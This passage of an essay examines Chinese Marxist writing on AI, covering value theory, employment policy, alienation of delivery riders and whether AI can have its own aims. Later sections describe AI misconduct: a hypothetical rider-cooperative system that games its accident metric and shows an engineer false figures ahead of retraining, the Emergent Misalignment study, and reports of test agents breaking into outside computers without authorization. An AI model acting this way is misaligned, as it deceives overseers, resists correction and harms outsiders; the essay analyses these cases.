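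Te Li, an economist at Yunnan Open University, revises the theory further in the American socialist magazine *Monthly Review*. In *From Classic Labor to the Labor of the 'General Intellect'*, Li (2026) argues that people and machines working together are now the main force in production, and that the concept of the laborer should include these combinations. He also writes that when "likes" decide what an online performer earns, user attention has replaced labor time as the measure of value. A more orthodox Marxist would answer that likes affect the performer's income, as fashion affects a tailor's, but do not change how value is measured. Li says he keeps the theory's basic principles, but he gives no method for calculating how much value an algorithm or a data set adds.

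Li expects AI to allow a working week of 20 to 30 hours or less. Firms might resist this for the same reason as the French proposal for a 33-hour week. If the workers in the example shared the remaining hours equally, each person's week would shrink from 40 hours to 16. To buy as much as before, they would need wages equal to 24 of the 32 hours of living labor. Profit would fall to 8 hours on an outlay of 52, a rate of about 15 percent.

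Cheng Meng, of Wuhan University's School of Philosophy, also sees a conflict between knowledge that society produces together and capital that a few people own. In the abstract of a May 2026 article, Cheng proposes freeing the general intellect through socialist public ownership. This argument doesn't require the theory of value, because someone who believed that machines create value could object just as strongly to a few companies owning what everybody's knowledge had made.

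### Whether the claim is true by definition

A critic can say that the argument is circular. If "value" means human labor time, then AI creates no value by definition, and neither does a horse that pulls a plow. That definition can't show that AI is less productive than people or that companies will always need workers.

The American Marxist George Caffentzis, whose view Huang Zaisheng discusses, offers a reason that doesn't depend on the definition. If people create value because they are skilled or inventive, he argues, then machines that became equally skilled and inventive would create it too. He instead distinguishes workers from machines by their ability to refuse to work, which forces employers to bargain with them. Huang objects that the power to refuse is worthless to people whom no one wants to hire. This is a good objection to relying on strikes for protection, but a weaker one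 to Caffentzis's explanation of why labor differs from machinery while employers still need labor.

Marxists can also defend a definition by showing that it helps to explain prices and profits. This is hard to test on a single company, because if a highly automated firm makes large profits, a Marxist can say that it captures value from workers elsewhere. According to Varoufakis, Chinese economists think this is how American technology companies profit, by siphoning off surplus value from material production. Economists would have to agree on how to count wages, imports and monopoly prices, then see whether profits across a whole economy fell over decades as automation advanced.

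### Production without workers

Full automation is a harder case than a very productive factory. If machines grow wheat, bake bread and build more machines, and nobody works anywhere in the chain, the bread contains no new labor. Its value falls to zero as the stored labor of the people who built the first machines runs out. The bakery's owner can still charge for the bread if hungry people have nowhere else to go. Marx accepted that some things, such as uncultivated land, have a price without having value. Prices and fortunes could therefore survive in an economy without value, but ownership of the machines, rather than a theory of value, would explain who was rich.

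Huang takes this possibility more seriously than Wang does and describes two versions of it under capitalism. In the first, machines outperform people at everything but never become conscious. A few experts run production, most workers lose their jobs, and technology companies may support a basic income so that people can still buy their products. In the second, machines do become conscious. Huang thinks AI agents could then become the new wage laborers and the movement of "value" could continue, though he puts the word in quotation marks and calls the result anti-human.

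That second scenario is hard to reconcile with the rest of Huang's article. Huang calls present AI agents "production proxies" that work under human supervision, and insists that they will remain tools however they develop. If a conscious agent that had to work for wages could create even something like value, being human would not be the real requirement for creating it. Wang avoids the question by saying that companies wouldn't dare use a complete substitute for people, since it might turn against them. That may be a good reason not to build one, but it doesn't settle whether such a substitute would create value.

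### Data as a factor of production

Chinese policy has listed data as a factor of production since 2019, alongside labor, land, capital and technology, and allows people to earn income from it. Marxists usually reconcile this with the claim that only labor creates value by arguing that a factor, such as land, can help produce wealth and earn its owner an income without creating value. Wang blurs this distinction by writing that data and ideas now contribute more to the "creation of value" but that living labor remains its only source.

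Data can also contain labor. When someone is paid to label 1,000 X-ray images, for example, that labor passes into the AI system as it would into any other machine. Huang also counts unpaid users, writing that they help improve a chatbot each time they ask it a question or correct its mistakes.

This is partly right, since companies do use such conversations to improve their models. But suppose a patient asks a chatbot about his medicine and points out that it has confused two drugs. He has helped the company, and he has also looked after his own health. If the whole conversation counts as labor, it's hard to say why walking with a phone that records traffic doesn't count too. And if all such activity creates value, nobody can calculate the transferred hours in an example like the one above, because they would include small amounts of time from millions of people.

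### What the government promises workers

Officials have to deal with unemployment whether or not philosophers agree about value. At local labor offices, the State Council's "AI Plus" opinion of August 2025 became a program of jobs and training. The Shanghai Municipal Human Resources and Social Security Bureau's *Notice on the 2026 Training and Certification of AI Promotion Officers* (2026), which implements the opinion, calls for using AI to create new jobs and improve old ones. The bureau offers a 40-class-hour course, up to half of it online, which districts can open to unemployed residents, people in casual work and students. The course could teach a shop assistant to use a chatbot, but it is too short to retrain a dismissed translator as an engineer.

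In June 2026, the State Council issued an "employment-first" plan for 2026 to 2030, the period of the 15th Five-Year Plan. The plan aims to create jobs with AI and to stabilize employment in labor-intensive industries, according to Huizhao Huang's *China unveils 'employment-first' plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs*. Shanghai's plan for the same years, dated 31 July, promises to ease both the shortage of jobs and the mismatch between jobs and skills.

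More detailed measures took longer. Xinhua's *China to unveil policy to address AI's impact on jobs* (2026) reported that the labor ministry had promised in January to issue a document on AI and jobs. On 10 October, vice minister Li Zhong announced an initiative on AI and employment, according to *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026). The General Office of the State Council published its guidelines on 23 October, with 18 tasks in six areas. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) lists job creation, training, employment services, labor protection and risk monitoring among them. The government also wants to improve social insurance for people in flexible work and to take account of AI in how income is distributed.

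The most specific proposal is an "unemployment buffer period". Rai (2026) explains in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* that companies introducing AI on a large scale should tell the affected workers in advance and help them retrain, change posts or find work elsewhere. Authorities should also assess the effect on jobs of some AI projects in fields that companies need permission to enter. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) adds that AI should go first to dangerous work and to industries short of workers, and that officials should manage its pace in labor-intensive industries.

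The State Council only encourages the buffer period, which would help workers most if it were compulsory. By comparison, a 1988 American law requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. The Chinese proposal also includes retraining and new posts.

### Dismissal and the figures on jobs

Chinese workers already have some protection under the Labor Contract Law. Suppose the translation agency replaces an employee of ten years with an AI system. The law lets an employer end a contract if a "major change in the objective circumstances" has made the contract impossible to carry out and the two sides can't agree on new terms. The agency would have to give 30 days' notice or an extra month's pay. It would also owe severance of one month's pay for each year of service, subject to a cap for high earners. If the dismissal is unlawful, the severance doubles,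 from ten months' pay to twenty.

The dispute would therefore depend on whether AI counts as a change in objective circumstances. The agency could say that customers will no longer pay for human translation. The translator could reply that the agency chose to buy the software, and that a business decision isn't like a flood or a new law. Her argument seems stronger if the agency is still profitable and has other work she could do. The agency would have a better case in a large layoff, because the law lists major technological innovation as a possible ground if the employer has first tried to change the contracts and follows the required procedure.

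Official figures show no collapse in employment. Huanqiu, the website of the Chinese *Global Times*, reports that China added 12.67 million urban jobs in 2025, that surveyed urban unemployment averaged 5.2 percent, and that the state subsidized more than 11 million training places. By the end of that year, more than 30 percent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about 3 million dollars) were using AI, according to China Media Group, the state broadcaster.

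China's employment figures do not establish that AI has eliminated few jobs. The official count of new urban jobs subtracts people who retire or die but not people whom employers dismiss, so it can stay high in a year of many layoffs. An average unemployment rate can also stay steady despite losses in one trade or among graduates looking for their first job. A company described as using AI may use it only to check one product for scratches. To measure the effect of AI, economists would have to compare similar workers in firms that adopted it early and late.

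### Whether the policy follows from the theory

Most of these measures don't depend on Marx. A government that thought machines created value could also retrain workers and insure them against unemployment, as many capitalist governments do. Qiu Chaoyi's defense of the Chinese approach, in a January 2026 commentary, doesn't depend on Marx either. Qiu argues that steam engines and assembly lines destroyed some jobs and created others, and points to the more than 70 new occupations that China recognized between 2021 and 2025.

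One Marxist reading supports faster automation. The Chinese Marxists whom Varoufakis describes hope that AI will reduce necessary labor to almost nothing in every industry at once, and so abolish value. They believe the Chinese state can fully automate production because it doesn't have to fear falling profits. But the October guidelines tell officials to be cautious in the industries where machines could save the most labor. The government may be right to be cautious, since a worker who loses her wage in 2026 can't live on abundance that might arrive in 2050. However, its reason is that people need jobs now, and a non-Marxist government could give the same reason.

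Wang's argument about buyers fits the policy better, because it gives the state a reason to protect workers' incomes even when companies can do without their labor. It doesn't settle how the state should do this, since retraining, a shorter work week and a basic income would all help people keep buying goods.

The theory could still help a government decide when to raise money for displaced workers. In the worked example, the first firm to adopt AI raises its profit from 40 hours to 56 and cuts its wage bill by 24 hours. It could pay the displaced workers two-thirds of their old wages and still make as much profit as before. Once every firm has adopted AI, profit is only 16 hours, and there is no extra profit to share. A government that followed the example would therefore collect the money from early adopters while their advantage lasted. China Daily quotes the Peking University economist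 Zhang Dandan as saying that the delay between a technical advance and its wide use gives policymakers time to prepare. Economists outside Marxism also regard an innovator's extra profit as temporary, so they could recommend the same policy.

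## Whether AI alienates people, and whether it can do so under socialism

Workers who keep their jobs despite automation and earn a decent wage can still be alienated in the sense Marx described in the *Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts of 1844*. Chinese authors who apply the idea to AI describe similar symptoms, such as people taking orders from algorithms, but disagree about the cause. An author who blames the technology itself has to accept that it could also alienate people in socialist China. The party cut short a debate about alienation under socialism in 1983.

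### Marx's four aspects and a delivery rider

In his 1844 manuscripts, Marx describes workers as alienated from their product, their own activity, their human essence and other people. When a rider delivers meals for a platform company, its software assigns his orders, plans his routes, sets a time limit for each trip and calculates his pay.

A delivery rider produces a record of how he delivered each meal, as well as the delivery itself. Suppose the limit for one trip is 35 minutes, and he discovers an alley that gets him there in 30. Other riders find the alley too, the company feeds data from their trips into its software, and the limit drops to 30 minutes, which makes his own work harder. This is a small example of Marx's claim that the more workers produce, the more powerful the world of objects that confronts them becomes.

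Alienation from activity means that the work doesn't belong to the worker's own life. Marx's test was whether people would avoid the work as soon as nothing forced them to do it. According to an essay on the website positions politics, platform workers repeatedly expressed the sentiment "Who would want to do this job if not for survival?" to a research team. None of them had real difficulty making ends meet, yet almost all felt very poor, so low pay wasn't the only problem. Algorithms can't be the whole explanation either, because Marx was describing wage labor long before computers, and many accountants would also say they work only to survive.

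Marx used "human essence" to mean the ability to produce freely and consciously. Unlike a bird, which builds the nest its species builds, people can choose what to make, and they make things they don't need for survival. A rider who plans his own route uses a little of this ability. Once software plans it, he contributes mostly physical effort. *A Historical Materialist Review of AI Technology Reshaping People's Labor* (2025) similarly defines labor as a process in which people put their own experience and effort into an object. By this definition, software does not perform labor even when it produces the same physical result as a person.

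The rider is alienated from other people because he competes with his colleagues for orders and knows his customers mostly through ratings. Marx inferred this aspect of alienation from the others. If workers' products and activity confront them as a foreign power, he wrote, they must belong to somebody, and that can only be other human beings, not gods or nature. The app seems to direct the rider, but managers decided what it should reward. Marx's inference therefore fits the rider's case well, though it leaves no place for a machine that dominates people on its own account.

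### Sun Weiping's "new alienation" and Wang Shuixing's reply

Sun Weiping, a philosopher at Shanghai University, thinks that AI requires a new theory of alienation. Sun published the argument in Chinese in 2020, in *Social Sciences in China*, and Sun (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Alienation of Human Beings*, presented it to English readers. It has three main premises:

1. AI has become the basic technical support of the whole society, so it dominates people openly or covertly and makes them "vassals" of a high-speed system.
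2. AI keeps replacing human work, so the "digital poor" lose both the opportunities and the sense of worth that work gave them.
3. Robots blur the boundary between humans and machines, which undermines people's position as conscious agents.

Sun concludes that AI has turned into a new external force that confronts its makers.

The point about the digital poor departs furthest from Marx's 1844 account of alienation, in which the worker suffers because an employer uses his labor. If drones replaced the delivery rider, he would have no product for a company to take and no activity for software to direct. Two of Marx's four aspects of alienation would hardly apply to him, though few people would call him free. That is a good reason to want a new theory. The claim about vassals is less clearly new, since companies and government agencies run the system that dominates people. A Marxist can ask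 whether users would still be vassals if they ran the system themselves.

Wang Shuixing replied in 2022 that AI is a "new confirmation" of the human essence. Wang places Sun's thesis among the "doomsday" theories of AI, next to Harari's useless class and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "singularity", and objects to scholars who blindly follow Western discourse. The objection fits Sun poorly, because Sun's main concept comes from Marx. Wang's own argument runs as follows:

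1. The human essence lies in labor and in social relations, and it develops as they do.
2. AI takes over monotonous work and connects people across the world, so on the whole it enriches both.
3. Where AI does alienate people, the social root is its capitalist application.
4. People who can invent a technology can also invent institutions to govern it.

Wang concludes that "new alienation" is only an episode in a history that moves forward.

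Sun and Wang could agree on every fact about the rider and still disagree about what causes the alienation. Sun thinks depending on an intelligent system is part of the problem, whoever owns it. Wang blames capital for making the system hostile, and thinks the same software would free the rider if society used it for everyone's benefit. In weighing gains and losses, Wang considers humanity's powers as a whole, while Sun considers the people whom those powers push aside.

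Wang's second premise is the easiest to test on the rider. Wang uses the smartphone as an example of how AI enriches social relations. The rider's phone may bring him 40 customers a day, but he sees each for only a few seconds at a door. He has more relations than a village postman had, but they are much thinner. *The Automation of Social Production and Its Consequences* (Hu Daping and Wang Xiaochun, 2026) aptly describes the general tendency, saying that AI is producing human relations with pressure but no density.

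A similar problem affects Wang's claim that the human essence develops however technology develops, since all technology is human. This may be true of the species, but the engineers who wrote the routing software became more skilled by writing it, and the rider who follows its directions did not. Wang also counts dealing with technology's risks as a further development of the human essence. If the software causes accidents and people correct it, the correction therefore confirms the human essence just as the software's success would, so the argument is little help in judging how much harm AI does before people correct it.

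Marx's text supports Wang less than Wang suggests. Wang quotes a passage from the 1844 manuscripts in which Marx calls the history of industry an open book of human powers and says that natural science has worked through industry to transform human life and prepare human emancipation. Wang leaves out the end of the sentence, where Marx says that the immediate effect of science had to be people's further dehumanization. Marx distinguished making an object, which expresses human powers, from losing control of it, which is alienation, and he thought that industry under capitalism involved both. AI could therefore confirm people's powers and alienate them at the same time, so Wang is wrong to treat a new confirmation and a new alienation as alternatives.

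Wang is also inconsistent about when alienation ends. In one passage, Wang writes that only socialism and communism can eliminate it. In another, Wang writes that people realize their essence only in a communist society, so alienation lasts for the whole transition to communism. The party says China is in the primary stage of socialism and still far from communism. The second passage therefore implies that people in China are still alienated to some degree, though Wang doesn't draw that conclusion.

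### The campaign of 1983

Two well-known party intellectuals concluded about four decades ago that people can be alienated under socialism. A socialist state with hardly any private capital had just put its citizens through the Cultural Revolution, and many Marxists wanted to explain this in Marx's own terms. *The Subjectivity in Dilemma* (Lei, 2024), a master's thesis on the period, describes how unorthodox East European Marxists, such as the Polish philosopher Leszek Kołakowski, attracted Chinese scholars and students. These East European writers read Marx as a humanist and opposed the official interpretation of Marx in their own countries.

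Wang Ruoshui, an editor at *People's Daily*, argued that alienation also occurs under socialism, and he gave three kinds of example. In a leader cult, people submit to an authority they created. In politics, officials who are supposed to serve the people become their masters. In the economy, badly chosen projects harm the people who build them. Zhou Yang, who had overseen culture for the party before the Cultural Revolution, took up the idea in a March 1983 speech for the centenary of Marx's death. He defined alienation as a process in which a subject's own activity produces its opposite, which then turns against the subject as an external, alien force. Zhou presented reform as the way to overcome these problems and did not call for an end to party rule.

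Senior leaders disagreed about how to respond. According to Lei, reformers such as Hu Yaobang, then general secretary, thought that Wang Ruoshui's 1983 essay "A Defense of Humanism" fit their policies. The conservative theorists Hu Qiaomu and Deng Liqun organized a conference to rebut it and attacked such views as "spiritual pollution". Deng Xiaoping sided with the critics in an October 1983 speech to the Central Committee that condemned talk of alienation under socialism. The campaign that followed lasted only a few months, but Zhou Yang publicly criticized himself and Wang lost his post. In January 1984, Hu Qiaomu published what became the official answer, that Marxists may use the concept of alienation to describe capitalism but should not use it to explain problems in a socialist society.

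Hu Qiaomu's side had a serious argument against applying the term "alienation" to socialism. Marx tied alienated labor to exploitation, in which one class owns what another produces. Without an exploiting class, alienation is left without an explanation. On this view, a corrupt official is a criminal or a leftover of the old society, not a product of socialism. Calling his conduct alienation suggests that the system keeps producing such people, which invites citizens to oppose it.

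The last step is about political consequences and doesn't show that the diagnosis is false. Explaining alienation as a leftover from the old society also becomes harder to defend as that society recedes into the past. In 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned bank depositors' health codes red, using software less than three years old in a state the party had governed for more than seventy years. The case closely fits Wang Ruoshui's second example, since public servants used a public tool against the people it was supposed to protect.

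The dispute was dangerous partly because both sides appealed to Marx. The Chinese scholar Cui Weiping, whom Lei quotes, compares Wang Ruoshui and his colleagues to religious reformers who still believed in the Bible but opposed the Church. Lei goes further and places Wang in the liberal tradition, although Wang's obituary in *The New York Times* called him a devoted Marxist to the end. Either label is compatible with his argument, because Marxists and liberals can both object to officials who become masters.

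Sun Weiping's description of AI closely resembles Zhou Yang's definition of alienation. In Sun's English abstract, AI "splits into its own opposites" and develops into an external alien force. The wording goes back to Hegel and is common among Marxists, so it doesn't prove that Sun was thinking of 1983. Still, a leading official journal published an account of alienation that doesn't make private ownership part of the definition.

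### Where Chinese authors place alienation now

Most recent authors still attribute AI's alienating effects to capitalism. Xiao Feng (2021), in *From the Machine Paradox to the Intelligence Paradox*, argues that capital used to extend exploitation through machines and now extends it through data, into people's minds and senses, and that only a change of system can end this. Li Mi (2021) draws the sharpest division in *An Ethical Examination of AI and People's Livelihood*, arguing that AI brings "evils" to people's livelihood under capitalism and "good" under socialism with Chinese characteristics. Lu Yankai and Zhang Liwei write about "digital capitalism" in *The Capitalist Production Logic of Digital Labor and Its Subjective Alienation*. Sun Wei (2025), in *Technological Alienation and Its Correction in the AI Era*, calls alienation through generative AI one of the most significant issues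 in capitalism's current development.

It is less clear where Chinese workers fit in. Song Xiangqing and Cheng Siying (2024) ask how China can give its people a better life "under the condition" of AI alienation. Their article's English title translates *yihua*, the usual Chinese word for alienation, as "dissimilation". The question makes sense only if the alienation affects people in China, yet they attribute it to AI's "capitalized application" and the logic of capital, and recommend the Chinese path to modernization as the remedy.

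By blaming the "logic of capital", an author can say that capital alienates Chinese workers without calling China capitalist, and this describes the rider's employer accurately. But if capital can alienate workers in a socialist country, socialism alone does not protect them.

The fullest of these articles is *Limits and Validity of Labour Emancipation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo (2025) of Fudan University's School of Marxism. It distinguishes four ways in which AI enters work, each with its own form of alienation. People who develop AI produce algorithms and data that companies own. People who work with AI lose the chance to decide things for themselves and may have to take instructions from it. AI replaces others, so the past labor stored in machines takes the place of living labor. People who use apps in their free time produce data for a company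 without noticing that they are working. The rider belongs in two of these groups, because the software directs his deliveries and learns from his movements.

Liu and Li argue that technology reduces the labor society needs and so prepares the way for free activity, though it cannot complete this process under capital. They think the result depends on who controls AI. In their best case, workers decide together how to develop algorithms, and a community of workers shares the data. They write that open-source projects point in this direction, but that the largest companies can absorb the results because they have more data, computing power and money.

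The second half of the article is weaker because the Chinese measures it praises don't meet that standard. Liu and Li's main example of overcoming technical alienation is a national project that sends data from eastern China to computing centers in the west over China Mobile's network. They say it brings infrastructure into the public system and breaks capital's monopoly on core technology. The project may well give smaller firms access to computing power, but it gives workers no vote on algorithms, and the rider's time limit would be the same wherever the company processed his data. Facebook and DeepSeek, their examples of monopoly and open source, are both private companies.

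Two of Liu and Li's other proposals would help him more. They want China to explore new labor relations between people and machines, and to end opaque algorithms' control over the work process. Chinese regulators took a step of this kind in July 2021, when they told food delivery platforms not to judge riders by the strictest result their algorithms produced. The measure addresses a problem that riders had in China, whether or not theorists call it alienation.

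Other authors write about people in general, which avoids the choice between capitalism and socialism. In *An Exploration into the Multiple Alienation of Human Beings in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Wu Feiyan and Zheng Yiming (2025) list unemployment, the feeling of being controlled by algorithms, the loss of face-to-face contact and the threat to people's dominant position. In their abstract, they don't mention capitalism and propose that people find ways to live in harmony with machines. The article appeared in the journal of the Guangdong provincial party school. Hu and Wang Xiaochun trace the problem to automation since the Industrial Revolution, and describe social images built on control technologies as a power standing above relations between people.

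These articles show that journals don't always follow the official answer of 1984, but none of them revives Wang Ruoshui's claim about officials. The phrase "human beings in the AI era" includes people in China, but it isn't an accusation against any Chinese institution. This wording may reflect caution about the old debate, or it may reflect the subject, since someone writing about chatbots has no particular reason to discuss leader cults. The articles don't provide enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

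### When the product has aims of its own

People made both the rider's software and the power-grid system that hid blackouts, yet both act on people as a foreign power and can do harm that nobody wanted. Marx often thought about such cases. In his account, competition forces even factory owners to do things that none of them chose. A reader of Marx should therefore find it easier than most people to believe that a human product could escape human control.

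The rider's software has power over him because it does what the company wants, whereas the grid system is dangerous because of the goals it learned. If engineers proved that the rider's software followed the company's intentions perfectly, he would be just as alienated, and perhaps more so, because the company could rely on it to enforce the limits. Even a paper list of piece rates, which has no goals, could alienate him.

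Suppose the riders now buy the platform and run it as a cooperative. They vote on time limits, own the data and share the profits, which is close to what Liu and Li hope for. They want fewer accidents, so they train the software to reduce accident reports. It learns to give the best orders to riders who never report accidents. Reports fall by half, but injuries stay the same. When an engineer prepares to retrain the software, it starts showing her false figures. The software is a misaligned agent even though no capitalist profits from it.

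Whether the cooperative's members are alienated depends on the definition. They are alienated under Zhou Yang's definition, since their own activity has produced something that turns against them as an alien force. But then alienation can occur without private ownership, and Wang Shuixing can't treat capitalist use as its root in every case. Marx's inference of 1844 implies that they are not alienated, because no other person owns their product or commands their work. That definition keeps alienation tied to capitalism but doesn't cover the misaligned agent. An author who wants to explain all of AI's dangers through alienation, and all alienation through capital, would have to reject one of the two definitions and still account for the cooperative.

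A Marxist could respond with another passage of the manuscripts, where Marx says that private property is at first a result of alienated labor and only later also a cause of it. Alienation would then be more basic than private property and could outlast it. The humanists of the 1980s could use this passage to help explain how officials become masters, but it still concerns the way people organize work, and the cooperative may organize its work very well and still choose a poor training signal.

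The two ideas therefore lead to different remedies. If the foreign power is really a relation between people, changing the relation removes it. The rider's time limits stop being someone else's command once he and his colleagues set them. Lan, in *Historical Materialist Reflections on the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, accordingly stresses that AI is a social issue and not merely a technical one. But if the power comes from an aim that a system has learned, a vote does not change that aim. The members need technical assurance, meaning evidence that the software behaves as intended when nobody is checking, and a way to stop it when it doesn't.

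Some Chinese authors discuss problems close to this one but do not propose the remedy. Wu and Zheng warn that a superintelligent AI with self-awareness could make alienation worse, but the cooperative's software can hide injuries without self-awareness. In *The Subject Status, Rights, Responsibilities and Obligations of Intelligent Robots*, Sun Weiping (2024) writes that robots' autonomous behavior is highly uncertain and risky, and that people and machines already compete for dominance in some fields, and calls for a radical renewal of theory. In *Digital-Intelligent Governance in the AI Era*, Chen Yun (2025) discusses alienation alongside "superalignment", the effort to align systems more capable than people, and recommends defending human subjecthood, reforming education and cooperating internationally.

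In *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm Facing the Dilemma of Reverse Value Alignment*, Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue (2026) fear that values could flow from AI to people instead of the other way. This would begin with deception about values, continue with people handing over their authority, and end in "reverse colonization". The sequence resembles alienation because a product gradually takes over its makers. They propose a balance between humans and AI as two subjects, but people would still have to detect the deception before they could establish that balance.

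Social change and technical assurance can also support each other. Even if riders can vote on how an algorithm is used, they can't control it if nobody understands it. Wang Shuixing concedes part of this point, writing that people are afraid they cannot yet truly understand AI, and cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's warning against giving AI systems too much autonomy before recognizing how fragile they are. Social change can help technical assurance in turn. A private platform might find the hidden injuries and not disclose them, because insurers like to see fewer accidents reported. A cooperative whose members suffer the injuries has a better reason to look for them, though it would still need someone with the technical skill to do so.

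## Whether an AI can be a subject with aims of its own

Chinese Marxists usually deny that software can have an aim of its own, even when it does something nobody told it to do, as the riders' software did when it hid injuries. They argue that only subjects have aims, and that people become subjects by living and working in society, which a machine doesn't do. Many of them also conclude that AI can't threaten humanity unless people use it to do so.

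### The argument from social practice

Yuan Wei and Wang Shuixing give full versions of this argument. Put together, they have five steps:

1. A being becomes a subject through social practice, the purposeful activity by which people change the world and are changed by it.
2. An AI system has no needs, social relations or practice of its own.
3. Any purpose in what it does therefore comes from the people who design and use it.
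4. If AI does harm, people have done the harm, through misuse or through a bad social system.
5. People who can invent a technology can also devise institutions to govern it.

The idea of purpose comes from a comparison in *Capital* that both authors quote. Marx writes that a bee's honeycomb would put many architects to shame, but that even the worst architect builds the cell in his head before he builds it in wax. Yuan thinks AI resembles the bee and in one respect falls short of it, because animals at least need food and drink. Yuan argues that a system without needs has no standard of its own by which to reshape the world.

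Yuan also says that practice requires creativity and self-awareness. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, didn't know it was playing Go. Yuan compares such a system to the man in the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room". The man knows no Chinese, but he follows an English rulebook so well that people outside the room take his written answers for a native speaker's. Yuan thinks this also applies to machine learning, because the algorithm determines from the start how and what a system can learn.

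Wang Shuixing puts more weight on where abilities come from. People learn to work by taking part in society, while AI gets its abilities from a system that engineers have built. Wang repeats a saying that AI has only as much intelligence as the human work that goes into it. In Wang's view, AI is a tool that carries its makers' will and motives, and because they control it through prior design, it only appears autonomous. In the 2022 article, Wang adds that AI may come to resemble people ever more closely but will never become a social being or a subject.

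Some of Yuan's evidence has become less convincing. Yuan wrote in 2021 that AI can't invent anything new, but *Constructing a New Type of Human-Machine Relationship in the Intelligent Era*, by Wang Yaqi (2026), describes a drug for fibrosis, a scarring disease, that has reached the second phase of clinical trials. Insilico Medicine used AI both to find the drug's biological target and to generate the molecule. Yuan could reply that the software only calculated and that the company's researchers did the inventing. That would preserve the premise, but "AI cannot create" would then no longer predict what AI will be unable to do.

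### Wang Shuixing on the end of humanity

Wang Shuixing's 2022 article uses the argument to reject four frightening predictions about AI: the singularity (when machine intelligence would overtake people's), the end of humanity, a useless class and absolute unemployment. Wang calls them all "counterfactual" risks, printing the English word beside the Chinese. The Chinese phrase could mean either that the risks are severely counterfactual or that they are severe but counterfactual. The first, more dismissive reading fits the context better, because Wang has just written that history moves forward and that AI will not end it.

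Wang cites the British sociologist Anthony Giddens for the idea of a counterfactual risk. The footnote refers to four pages of the Chinese edition of *The Consequences of Modernity* without quoting them. In that book, Giddens calls dangers such as nuclear war counterfactual because nobody can learn about them from experience. Clear proof that such a danger was real would come only with the disaster itself. He considered these dangers real and worried that people would grow numb to them. Wang draws nearly the opposite lesson, since Giddens took no comfort from the lack of past cases.

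In a 2021 article on the labor theory of value, by contrast, Wang asks whether an AI with the same standing as people would also marry, shop, demand higher wages and even unite with others in a revolution against human rule. Wang writes that an AI able to fully replace human labor might well form an anti-human "consciousness".

The two articles are consistent if the 2021 passage describes a machine that can't exist. Perhaps only a social being could replace people completely, and no AI can be a social being. This reading fits the quotation marks around "consciousness" and the 2022 article's claim that AI can replace people's ordinary labor but not people.

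But in the 2021 passage Wang says only that producers might not be willing to use the machine even if somebody built it, not that nobody could build it. Wang also accepts in the same article that AI can in theory already take over human labor in almost every field, which would put present AI close to the dangerous kind. If doing all human work would be enough to produce a hostile will, then such a will can come from ability, without a life in society, which contradicts the first premise.

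Wang's confidence in the producers is also surprising, given that the article criticizes capitalist countries' pandemic policies. A company that put profit before human life would be unlikely to give up the most productive machine ever built because it might rebel, especially if a competitor was ready to use it.

In a 2021 article, Wang did take one danger to human survival seriously. Wang quotes the former diplomat Fu Ying, who considers the weaponization of AI inevitable. Wang argues that AI therefore threatens humanity's existence under capitalism, and proposes that the whole world move toward socialism. This is consistent with the 2022 article if its "counterfactual" risks include only those in which AI ends humanity by itself. In that case, the 2022 article dismisses much less than it appears to, since people could still destroy themselves with AI.

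### Harm without a subject

Yuan says that anyone who fears being ruled by AI assumes that AI is human and more capable than existing humans. This is the argument's weakest point, because something can be dangerous without being human or a subject. Marx's bee has no plan in its head, but it can still sting, and its sting doesn't carry out a beekeeper's purpose.

People breed bees, which weakens a possible Marxist objection that people make AI but not bees. In 1957, swarms of African honeybees escaped from a breeding program in Brazil that was meant to improve honey production. They interbred with local bees and spread through much of the Americas, reaching Texas in 1990. Their descendants defend their nests far more aggressively than European honeybees do and have killed people. These attacks were not part of the breeders' purpose, and nobody has managed to reverse the bees' spread.

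Searle's room shows the same gap if its rulebook is written differently. In his version, the book's author knows what the answers mean. Suppose instead that a bank's computer compiles the book by trying billions of rules and keeping the ones whose answers customers rate highly. Some of these rules produce flattering answers that lead customers to make risky investments. The customers lose their savings even though the man in the room doesn't understand the answers and nobody intended the flattery. Developers now train AI systems in a way closer to this than to Searle's version.

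Yuan therefore uses "purpose" in two senses. He shows at most that AI lacks purposes in the architect's sense of a plan that somebody consciously holds. To conclude that harm by AI is always harm by people, he would also have to show that AI systems never steer toward results their makers didn't intend, and claims about needs, consciousness or social life don't settle that.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the objection in *Human Compatible* (2019), which Wang Yaqi cites. He imagines a program that will destroy humanity if someone runs it, and argues that learning the program is also conscious would not change anyone's prediction, because the danger depends on what the program can do.

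A 2025 experiment supports the objection. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained language models on thousands of coding requests, each answered with code that had undisclosed security flaws. The strongest model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and sometimes said that AI should enslave people. The effect disappeared when the requests explained that the flawed code was for a security class. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue describe the result as an all-round "moral collapse", which is too strong, since the model still gave acceptable answers to most questions. The model was also only answering questions, not carrying out a plan. But the researchers had trained it only to write flawed code, and their examples didn't contain the wider hostility.

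In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that AI agents had broken into outside organizations' computers without authorization during security tests. The evaluation group METR, which investigated the OpenAI case, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

These cases are consistent with part of the Marxist argument, because human mistakes contributed. The testers had asked for hacking, though not of those targets, and Anthropic's tests were badly configured. But the break-ins weren't misuse, because no person wanted them, and they weren't simple breakdowns like a faulty sensor, because the agents had to find their own way in. Both companies could see that their agents had done something dangerous without first deciding whether the agents were subjects.

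### Where an AI's aims come from

A Marxist can concede that AI has aims and ask where they come from. A company chooses what training will reward, and it may choose test scores because they are easy to measure. The system also learns from text that people have written and from corrections by paid workers. On this account, even an aim that no one intended is a social product.

This reply is closer to Marx than the view of AI as a passive tool is. In his *Economic Manuscripts of 1857–1858*, he describes the machine as a virtuoso with a soul of its own in the mechanical laws acting through it. Wang Yaqi, who teaches at a medical university's School of Marxism, quotes the passage and adds that capital gave the machine this soul. The *Communist Manifesto* goes further and compares modern bourgeois society to a sorcerer who can no longer control the powers he has called up.

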